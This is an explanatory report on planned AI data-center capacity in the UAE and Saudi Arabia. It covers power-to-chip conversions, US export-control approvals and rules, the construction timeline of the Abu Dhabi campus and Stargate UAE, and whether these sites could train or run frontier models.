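# How much AI computing capacity the UAE and Saudi Arabia will have, and whether it will train or run frontier models

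## How AI data-center capacity is counted, and what training and inference require

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of chips made for the arithmetic behind AI models, with the power supply and cooling those chips need. Most of the largest are in the United States. Since May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have announced plans that would make the Gulf another major host, mostly with American chips and partners.

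G42, a local AI company, leads the UAE's biggest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi. The official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), describes a 1-gigawatt (GW) data center inside a planned 5 GW campus. In Saudi Arabia, Humain, an AI company owned mainly by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 GW, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). For scale, all the data centers OpenAI rented at the end of 2025 totaled 1.9 GW, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

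Very little of the Gulf's 11 GW is running. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that in December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-center builder, said it had finished the Abu Dhabi campus's first two buildings and was starting to commission them. They account for 200 megawatts (MW), or 4% of the campus's planned capacity. Across the Middle East, companies that rent out data-center space had roughly 500 MW in operation in spring 2026, according to a trade-press figure in Informa Connect's *Middle East data centers* (2026). That figure covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. To estimate how much of the 11 GW will become working chips and when, and whether anyone will use them to build the most capable models or only to run models built elsewhere, we need to know what a figure in gigawatts counts.

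### From a press release to working chips

A data center goes through about eight stages: announcement, financing, power connection, completion of the building, export permission, chip delivery, commissioning and use. The stages overlap, and their order varies. News reports give capacity in megawatts at every stage, usually in the same words.

An announcement of data-center capacity is only a loose commitment. It usually gives the size of the finished campus but a firm date only for the first phase, and plans can change. Six people familiar with the Abu Dhabi project told Reuters in September 2026 that officials were revising it after Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf. Four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of the single campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 says work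 is progressing as planned.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size and cost of AI data centers, assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. About $26 billion of that is for servers and networking, and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. At Epoch AI's rate, that would pay for about 66 MW, or 1% of Humain's plan, if Humain didn't borrow against it.

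*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) compares the Abu Dhabi campus's electricity demand at full size to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. New generation and substations therefore have to be ready when the buildings are. Informa Connect, an industry events organiser, tells buyers to expect new capacity in steps of 100 to 200 MW, as fast as grid connections and generation allow.

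The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but projects can run late. Khazna planned to have a 100 MW site in the emirate of Ajman working by the third quarter of 2025, according to Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*. In December 2026, the company was still about to deliver it, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*.

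The next stage is US export approval, which a site in Texas does not need. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a Gulf buyer needs its approval before Nvidia or another American supplier can ship them. An approval sets a maximum on what the buyer may import, but the buyer may not yet have paid for the chips or have a data center with the power to run them.

After delivery, technicians have to install the chips. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, disclosed in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By the end of that year, it said this took weeks. The delay matters because the stock of chips is growing so quickly. If the lag between sale and use is six months instead of three, Epoch AI's estimate of the AI compute in use worldwide at the end of 2025 falls by a quarter.

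Commissioning means testing power, cooling and networks under load before handing the site to its user. The first Abu Dhabi buildings were at this stage in December 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page on the campus's first phase, listed 0 MW in operation on November 18 and projected that both buildings would be operational by December 1. The forecast relied on a year-old satellite image, and Khazna's account suggests that date was slightly early.

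Epoch AI estimates that average consumption at a working site is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Working sites can also lose capacity. The Iranian attacks of March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported.

One Saudi site shows how widely capacity figures can vary. Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In September 2026 the site could accurately be described as a 1.5 GW project, a 100 MW project or a site with nothing running. A fair comparison between the Gulf and the United States uses capacity at the same stage on the same date, because comparing one side's plans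 with the other's operating capacity favors the side counted by its plans.

Capacity figures can be compared only if they count the same kind of capacity. The trade press expects the Middle East's rentable data-center space to grow from 500 MW to about 1.5 GW by 2030. Informa Connect points out that this forecast counts space that outside customers can lease, and that the big national campuses may never come onto that market, so the forecast doesn't necessarily contradict the larger plans of G42 and Humain.

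### From megawatts to chips

Data centers have two power figures. Facility power is everything the site can draw, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. IT power is the part available to the computing equipment. Epoch AI converts between them with a ratio for peak conditions:

facility power = IT power × 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or × 1.4 for most others

If the Abu Dhabi campus's 5 GW is facility power, its chips get between 3.6 and 4.2 GW. Press reports on Gulf projects seldom specify whether they mean facility power or IT power. Epoch AI treats the campus's 1 GW first phase as IT power, which would cost about $38 billion under its cost model. Reuters reports a price of $30 billion, which matches Epoch AI's typical cost for a gigawatt of facility power. The 1 GW may therefore be facility power, but building costs vary too much to be sure.

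When a data center's owner doesn't disclose the number of chips, outsiders can estimate its capacity from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that figure to estimate IT power. It checks the result against building and air-quality permits where these exist.

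Going from power to chips takes a little arithmetic. The chip most relevant to the Gulf is Nvidia's GB300, which comes in racks (tall cabinets) of 72. The market-research firm TrendForce estimates that each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, a figure that The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* applies to the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi:

- 200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW per rack ≈ 1,400 racks
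- 1,400 racks × 72 chips ≈ 100,000 chips
- 100,000 chips × 2.5 ≈ 250,000 H100-equivalents

The last line gives capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit for comparing different chips. The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in training. A site's H100-equivalents are the combined peak speed of all its chips divided by the peak speed of one H100. Epoch AI estimates 253,000 for the same 200 MW, so each GB300 counts as about two and a half H100s.

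These are round numbers, and they tend to be high. Epoch AI's method adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which lowers the estimate from 100,000 chips to about 90,000. If the 200 MW is facility power, the 1.4 ratio would make the estimate fall further, to about 64,000. Reported chip counts can also be ambiguous because Nvidia calls a board with two of these chips a "superchip". A report of "50,000 GB300s" could therefore mean 100,000 chips, though Epoch AI finds that industry sources usually mean single chips.

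The amount of compute per megawatt is not fixed, because each generation of chips does more with the same electricity. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 came to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 900 per megawatt, from a mix of older and newer chips. The first Abu Dhabi buildings should provide about 1,270 per megawatt. Epoch AI's projection implies about 2,200 per megawatt for the 800 MW that would follow by January 2028. A gigawatt that comes online two years late will therefore probably provide more compute than it would have on schedule, although everyone else's new capacity will also provide more compute per gigawatt by then.

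H100-equivalents measure only peak speed, not memory or the network between chips. Because of this, and because inference often uses number formats shorter than 8 bits, the unit suits training better than inference.

### What training and inference ask of a site

Training is the computation that creates or improves a model. It begins with pre-training, in which a program adjusts the model's weights (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behavior) so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous collection of text and other data. Developers split the data among tens of thousands of chips or more. Each group of chips calculates from its share how the weights should change, and all the groups must combine their results before the next step can start. This repeats, often every few seconds, for weeks or months.

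Pre-training works best with a very large number of chips in one place, connected by a very fast network, because every step waits for the slowest link. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) described Colossus 1, a Memphis site with some 230,000 Nvidia chips, as the largest single coherent cluster then in full operation, excluding Google, which is adept at spreading one training run over several data centers. A single site is therefore strongly preferred but not strictly necessary. In Abu Dhabi, the same total power would be harder to use for a single run if it were spread across scattered sites.

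Pre-training has no users waiting on it, so it can be done anywhere with enough electricity. One failed chip can halt the whole job, but engineers save copies of the model's weights at intervals and restart from the latest one. A short power cut therefore sets the work back by some hours, and nobody outside the company notices. Losing the site for months would be much more serious.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later in training. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to favor whatever scored well. For long tasks, most of the computing goes into producing the attempts. The machines that do this need a recent copy of the weights and a way to return their attempts, but they exchange little data with one another. They can therefore be in a different building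 or country from the chips that update the weights, connected by a long-distance link. If some of them fail, the run continues more slowly. A run can last days or months, and it doesn't need to be near users. A Gulf site could therefore help train a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the most capable of its time, without hosting the whole run.

Inference is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks. One copy of a large model fits on anything from a few chips to a rack or so. Each copy works independently, so a 20 MW site can serve users about as well per chip as a 1 GW site. A fast network matters almost only among the chips running the same copy. Inference runs continuously, demand varies through the day, and an outage affects users immediately unless the operator has spare chips elsewhere to take over.

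Running a model far from its users adds a fraction of a second to each exchange, which is a nuisance in a spoken conversation but unnoticeable in a programming task that takes an hour. The law can limit where inference runs more than speed does. Under Saudi Arabia's data-protection law, remote access from abroad counts as a transfer of personal data, according to legal guidance cited by Informa Connect, so a Saudi bank or ministry may want the model to run inside the kingdom even if it has a fast connection to a data center in Frankfurt.

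### The largest sites today

The best way to judge whether a Gulf site matters to frontier training is to compare it with the largest AI data center operating on the same date. In September 2026 that was Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 946 MW of IT power. In early November Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, topped Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* with 1,037 MW. By late November Colossus 2 had grown to 1,246 MW and was again the largest. The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for the top five, followed by the first Abu Dhabi buildings.

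| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Abu Dhabi, first two buildings (in commissioning) | G42 (likely) | 200 | 253,000 |

About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because Amazon fills it with its own Trainium chips, which deliver less peak speed per megawatt than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

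The record for IT power at one site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, Epoch AI found in September 2026. The endpoints alone, 237 MW in August 2024 and 1,246 MW in November 2026, give a doubling time closer to twelve months. Measured in H100-equivalents, the record has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's separate series on compute, because chips improve while sites grow.

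When the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the largest site in that series had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The campus's first 200 MW would have exceeded that. In December 2026, the same 200 MW is still being commissioned and amounts to about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the full 1 GW first phase to reach 2 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, the same month it expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million.

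A data center can be much smaller than the largest ones and still host a frontier training run, because the largest usually do several jobs at once. According to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, the largest training run in Epoch AI's database as of August 2026 drew a little over 100 MW. On that evidence, 200 MW of GB300s would be enough for a frontier run. The evidence is thin because developers have disclosed little about the computing behind their recent models, and the largest runs of 2026 may well have drawn several times as much power.

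## How many AI chips the United States allows the Gulf to buy

The first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus have room for 64,000 to 100,000 GB300s, depending on what their 200 MW includes. Until July 2026, the only approval the US government had announced for G42 covered 35,000. The UAE's main buyers can now import AI chips without individual licenses, and no published rule caps the number. Saudi buyers still need licenses.

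### From an understanding to a first delivery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls and sets different rules for different groups of countries. Its rules have required a license to export the most capable AI chips anywhere, but according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS has enforced this only for three groups of countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in one of those three groups, D:4, which exists because of concerns about missile technology.

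News reports in May 2025 said that Washington and Abu Dhabi had reached a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About 20%, or 100,000, would go to G42, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. The regulation of July 2026 cites the AI framework that the two governments agreed on in May 2025 but contains no quota, so the 500,000 figure still rests on press reports.

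For six months after the May understanding, Commerce announced no licenses for G42 or Humain, though Microsoft obtained separate ones for its own UAE data centers. On November 19, 2025, it approved both companies. Each could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that day that BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies. G42's approval covered about a third of the chips that the May understanding would have given it every year. Humain's covered 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had said a few hours earlier that it planned to buy.

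Almost six more months passed before any delivery became public. In May 2026, a year after the two governments agreed the framework, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that a first shipment of advanced chips had arrived and that others would follow, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*. The announcement did not include the number of chips or the recipient. Microsoft already had Nvidia chips in the country, so the ambassador presumably meant the first batch under the 2025 deal.

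### What the ceilings amount to

The arithmetic is the same as for the first Abu Dhabi buildings. For one of the November approvals:

35,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack × 140 kW per rack ≈ 68,000 kW, or about 70 MW

| Ceiling or plan | GB300s | H100-equivalents | Power for the racks (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 | 68 |
| Humain's approval, November 2025 | 35,000 | 88,000 | 68 |
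| G42's share of the May 2025 understanding, per year | 100,000 | 250,000 | 194 |
| US companies' share, per year | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 778 |
| Whole understanding, per year | 500,000 | 1,250,000 | 972 |
| Humain's purchase plan, November 2025 | 600,000 | 1,500,000 | 1,167 |

The power figures cover only the racks. Other computing equipment, cooling and electrical losses would raise 68 MW to as much as 109 MW at the site's grid connection. If Commerce was counting Nvidia's two-chip boards rather than single chips, the figures for the November approvals double.

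The two approvals total 175,000 H100-equivalents, about 12% of what Colossus 2 had a year later. G42's half would fill between a third and just over half of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. That is very little for a 5 GW campus but not negligible for training, since the largest run in Epoch AI's database drew a little over 100 MW, and 35,000 GB300s working on a single job would come fairly close to that.

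G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 200 MW annually. At that rate, and with today's chips, G42 alone would need five years to fill the campus's 1 GW first phase and about 25 to fill all 5 GW. The full 500,000 chips a year would fill the first phase in about a year. The size of the campus therefore depends mostly on whether American companies use their share.

The understanding and the approvals are also measured differently. The reported 500,000 is a number of chips, so the computing power it allows grows with each new generation. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the November approvals are for computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s, so a buyer who waits for a faster chip gets fewer chips.

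### The rule of July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which has much easier access to controlled American goods. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) attributes the move to the UAE's standing as a US Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

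The change of group did not by itself free the chips. Since BIS was enforcing the license requirement only in certain groups, moving the UAE out of D:4 would have ended it for every buyer in the country. BIS prevented this by writing the UAE back into the requirement by name, and then exempting a list of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
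- G42 and its cloud arm, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license, including MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. BIS says it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably. Anthropic isn't on the list either, but its supplier Amazon is. A company can ask BIS to add it to the list, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

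A shipment can go without a license only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. The purchaser doesn't have to be, so a bank or leasing company could apparently buy chips for G42 to use. The list gives no addresses for G42 and Core42, so their permission doesn't seem to depend on the Abu Dhabi campus. That would matter if officials spread the project over several sites, as Reuters' sources expect.

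The number of license applications avoided is a poor measure of the exemption's effect, because a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips and take months. BIS expects the whole rule, which also covers satellites, military goods and oil equipment, to eliminate about 50 applications a year. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the rule also removed limits on American companies, such as Microsoft and OpenAI, that plan data centers in the UAE.

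The exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, nine months after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then the two companies must have become American companies or must apply to keep their status. UAE officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company with mainly American owners, according to the *Journal*'s sources. The exemptions for the American companies on the list don't expire, so if G42's lapsed, Microsoft or OpenAI could keep importing chips for their own use in Abu Dhabi, while G42 would have to apply for licenses again.

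The exemption also rests on political commitments. The UAE has reaffirmed a promise to match its AI spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would let American officials check its clusters for misuse. Some in Washington doubt that this is enough. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Journal* that help against Iran doesn't show that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

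### Whether any rule limits what the chips do

The July rule does not reserve the chips for inference, cap the size of a training run or limit a model's capability. It covers items including GPUs for both training and inference, as the law firm Covington notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The rule would therefore not stop OpenAI from training its next frontier model in Abu Dhabi.

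Being on the list does not override Part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts shipments according to who will use the goods and for what, such as missile programs. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a restriction to that part, the closest thing to a limit on use that applies to a Gulf data center. An exporter now needs a license for AI chips if it knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the aim as keeping such companies from training or running advanced models on American chips abroad.

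Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could legally rent them. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new threshold is low. BIS sets it at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 16,000:

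12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That is a few racks of GB300s, or 0.3% of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading a Chinese customer over several sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The license requirement also applies if a site takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days from November 19, 2026, to get a license. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

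The published rules therefore restrict a Gulf operator's customers by nationality but don't limit model size. The same November rule also formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. This removed the export category for model weights, which could have been a legal obstacle for an American developer that wants to keep a copy of its best model in the Gulf.

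Private conditions are harder to rule out, because export licenses can contain terms that outsiders never see. The security requirements attached to the November 2025 approvals could in principle restrict who uses the chips or how. This uncertainty is greater for Saudi Arabia, where all the large purchases still depend on licenses.

### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule and remains in Group D:4. The license requirement for D:4 countries still applies, according to Morrison Foerster's account of the November rule. The most recent limit made public for a Saudi buyer is 35,000 GB300s, for Humain.

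American companies also need a license to ship AI chips to Saudi Arabia. xAI can bring chips into Abu Dhabi without one, but its exemption covers only the UAE. The November rule imposed new license requirements on five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that file reports. That exception does not cover the older country groups, which include Saudi Arabia, so on this reading an American company can ship AI chips to Malaysia more easily than to Saudi Arabia.

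Humain and its partners will need approval for far more chips than Commerce allowed Humain in November 2025. A 500 MW data center that Humain and xAI announced the same day as that approval would take 160,000 to 260,000 GB300s, roughly five to seven times the number approved. Humain's full plan of more than 6 GW would take millions of GB300s.

BIS has not said why it treats the two countries differently, but its stated reasons for helping the UAE may explain the difference. It cites the country's military support against Iran and its own export-control system, which an American officer posted there helps to monitor. The UAE also lobbied hard. Its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, had sought chip access for years, and UAE officials went directly to the White House once the fighting began, the *Journal* reported.

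Humain would struggle to copy G42's plan to become an American company, because the Saudi state's investment fund owns most of Humain. A Saudi exemption could still cover Humain, but BIS would have to name it expressly, because the UAE's blanket exemption for government agencies leaves out state-owned corporations.

### Supply after permission

US approval allows Nvidia to sell chips to G42 and Humain but doesn't require it to. The two companies compete for Nvidia's output with the American cloud companies, which order more and have bought from it for longer. The terms of the Gulf contracts are private, so it is uncertain what priority Nvidia gives those orders.

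Humain's plan with Nvidia gives the clearest evidence about timing. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain announced the plan in October 2026, to install about 27,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia with up to 84 MW of capacity. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of this capacity.

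If the GPUs are GB300s, their racks would draw 53 MW. Adding Epoch AI's allowances for other computing equipment, cooling and losses brings the total to 84 MW, which matches the announced figure, so that figure probably covers the whole facility. The match could be a coincidence, since later generations of chips would need more power per GPU.

These 27,000 GPUs could fit within the approval for 35,000. If they do, Humain had left at least three-quarters of that approval unused for eleven months, and something other than US export limits was holding it back. If earlier purchases had already used too much of the approval, or if the new GPUs are much faster than GB300s, Humain needs further licenses.

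A lack of money may have held it back. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, 35,000 GB300s would cost about $1.8 billion, or $50,000 a chip. Buildings and utilities bring the total to $2.6 billion, about what Humain was trying to raise from investors in September 2026. A full year's 500,000 chips would cost about $25 billion, excluding buildings. The UAE has more money for its size, but it has also promised to match its spending at home with spending in the United States. If that means dollar for dollar, a $38 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi would require another $38 billion in the United States.

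Turmoil at Nvidia adds further uncertainty. Hancock writes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his personal relationships. President Trump said that a push for Huang's return "isn't a bad idea", according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026). On December 4 Nvidia told the US securities regulator that it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, partly because senior managers had not reported personal relationships. AFP's report on the filing, *Nvidia admits control failures as Trump defends Huang* (2026), refers to Huang as chief executive again.

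None of this concerns Nvidia's ability to make chips. The two analysts Hancock interviewed don't expect the company to abandon Gulf orders. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute points out that the G42 and Humain deals rest on agreements between governments, but he thinks the deals lose some momentum without Huang. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assumes that Nvidia will honor its contracts, check more carefully who uses the chips and announce fewer new deals.

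The smuggling scandal is more likely to affect the Gulf through Washington. Huang acknowledged in testimony to Congress that chips had been smuggled to China, according to AFP's *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026), and senior members of both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defense bill. Congress has limited direct power over licenses, which the executive branch grants. Saudi Arabia is more exposed than the UAE because a slower or more cautious licensing office would immediately delay its purchases. In the UAE, G42 would be affected in April 2027, the deadline for it to become an American company or ask the Commerce Department to renew its exemption.

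## The UAE–US AI Campus and Stargate UAE

The UAE–US AI Campus, G42's 5 GW project in Abu Dhabi, includes a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is in two buildings that Khazna finished in December 2026. These buildings are the only part of the campus reported as built.

Six companies announced Stargate UAE together in May 2025. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will manage its operations, according to Verdict's *G42 and partners to build 1GW Stargate AI data centre* (2025). Fast Company Middle East reports that Nvidia is supplying GB300 systems, Cisco is supplying the networking, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank is providing some of the money. No company has publicly taken space in the campus's other 4 GW.

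| Part of the project | Capacity | Named user | State in December 2026 | Latest completion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | OpenAI | Built, commissioning starting | End of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | OpenAI | Contractors mobilizing for the next phase | January 2028 (Epoch AI), October 2028 (G42) |
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | None beyond Stargate UAE | Layout under revision, according to Reuters' sources | None |

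News reports often confuse these figures, partly because "first phase" has two meanings. The U.S. Department of Commerce uses "Phase 1" of the campus to mean the whole 1 GW cluster. But that cluster is itself being built in five phases, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), and G42 often calls the first 200 MW the first phase. Nagraj's December 2026 report that the campus's first phase was complete referred to those 200 MW, a fifth of Commerce's Phase 1.

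Official figures also conflict. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives 500 MW as the capacity coming online at the campus in 2026. The page mentions the export rule of July 2026, so the figure isn't simply left over from an early plan. A UAE statement of May 2026 gave 200 MW, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, and Khazna gave the same figure in December. The embassy may have reached 500 MW by adding the campus's 200 MW to Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman and a 200 MW expansion for Microsoft, which *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists separately. That explanation is only a guess, but 200 MW is clearly the better figure for the campus.

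It is unclear whether the 1 GW is IT power or facility power. In May 2025, the trade site Developing Telecoms described it as the designed IT load, which supports Epoch AI's reading. But the site attributed this to Commerce, whose announcement refers only to a "1GW AI Datacenter".

### Building the first 200 MW

The Commerce Department announced on May 15, 2025, that G42 had broken ground. According to Epoch AI, satellite images show land clearing for the first two buildings from June 9. Maccioni (2025) reported for Reuters that in October the US and the UAE still hadn't finalized the campus deal because of American concerns about the UAE's ties to China. G42 didn't get permission to import 35,000 GB300s until November, months after it began building.

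By December 2025, more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42. He also gave the most precise public target for the first 200 MW, saying it would be "in place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). The partners had earlier promised only 2026.

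The war with Iran began two months later. People familiar with the matter told Al-Eqtisadiah that state-backed companies kept building after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. By June, officials expected the first phase to start operating "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. In early December, Khazna announced that both buildings were finished and commissioning was starting.

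The project therefore missed the third-quarter target by at least two months. That is a small delay for construction in a country under missile attack, and Khazna put up both buildings in about 18 months. But if testing runs past December, the project will also miss the date it originally promised, which was 200 MW in 2026.

Nobody has reported any chips running at the campus. Epoch AI listed its operating capacity as zero on November 18, 2026, and Khazna's announcement covered only the buildings. The UAE received chips in May, about seven months before the buildings were finished, but the ambassador didn't say where they would go. G42 could have stored them, installed them hall by hall as construction advanced, or used them at another site.

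The campus will give G42 far more computing capacity than it has now. Al Mubarak said in December 2025 that the UAE had a "couple of thousand" chips, presumably not counting Microsoft's. The first two buildings have room for at least 64,000 GB300s, roughly 30 times as many.

### How Epoch AI estimates the site

Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity of the first two buildings at 253,000 H100-equivalents and their cost at $7.6 billion. For the full 1 GW, it estimates about 2 million H100-equivalents and $37.9 billion. These estimates combine satellite images, company statements and a forecast of which chips will be available. At many sites Epoch AI can estimate power from the cooling equipment, but it lists the cooling in Abu Dhabi as unknown. Its 200 MW figure therefore probably comes from G42's announcements, with the images used mainly to date the construction. If so, Epoch AI hasn't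 independently confirmed the power figure.

The newest image dates from November 16, 2025, almost 13 months before Khazna declared the buildings finished. It shows the two buildings partly built and no clear sign of work on others. Epoch AI estimated when the two would open by comparing them with a similar building that Khazna had started earlier, in the emirate of Ajman.

Khazna announced the Ajman data center, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, in October 2024. According to EtihadWE (2024), a UAE utility, Khazna had already broken ground and expected to finish within 15 months, by about January 2026. An earlier plan was to finish in the third quarter of 2025. But Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*, apparently from spring 2025, reports that the steel structure was complete and gives December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

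In the November 2025 images, the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. Epoch AI concluded that all three would be operating by December 2026. This was a good forecast of construction, since Khazna finished the Abu Dhabi buildings and was about to deliver Ajman in the same month.

The Ajman delay is also less worrying than it looks, because Khazna seems to have lost most of the year early in the project and then roughly kept to its revised date, even through the war. If the company filled Ajman with GB300s as well, that building would add about 125,000 H100-equivalents, half as many as the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi. Ajman isn't part of the campus, so its capacity doesn't count toward Stargate UAE's total.

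### When the full gigawatt could be running

Epoch AI's median estimate is that the cluster will reach its full 1 GW in January 2028, but this depends on assumptions about buildings whose construction had not visibly begun. In its optimistic case, Khazna starts eight more 100 MW buildings at once in December 2025, each takes a year and a half like the first two, and the cluster reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. The median estimate adds a few months because builders usually stagger their starts, as they did at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

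The 18 months per building was about right. The starting date probably wasn't. In December 2026, according to Telecompaper, Khazna was only beginning to mobilize for the next phase, which normally means bringing in contractors, workers and machinery. If major work on the other eight buildings hadn't begun before then, Epoch AI's dates need to move back by about a year:

- all eight buildings started together: third quarter of 2028
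- starts staggered as in Epoch AI's median case: around January 2029
- four phases of 200 MW built strictly one after another, at 18 months each: end of 2032

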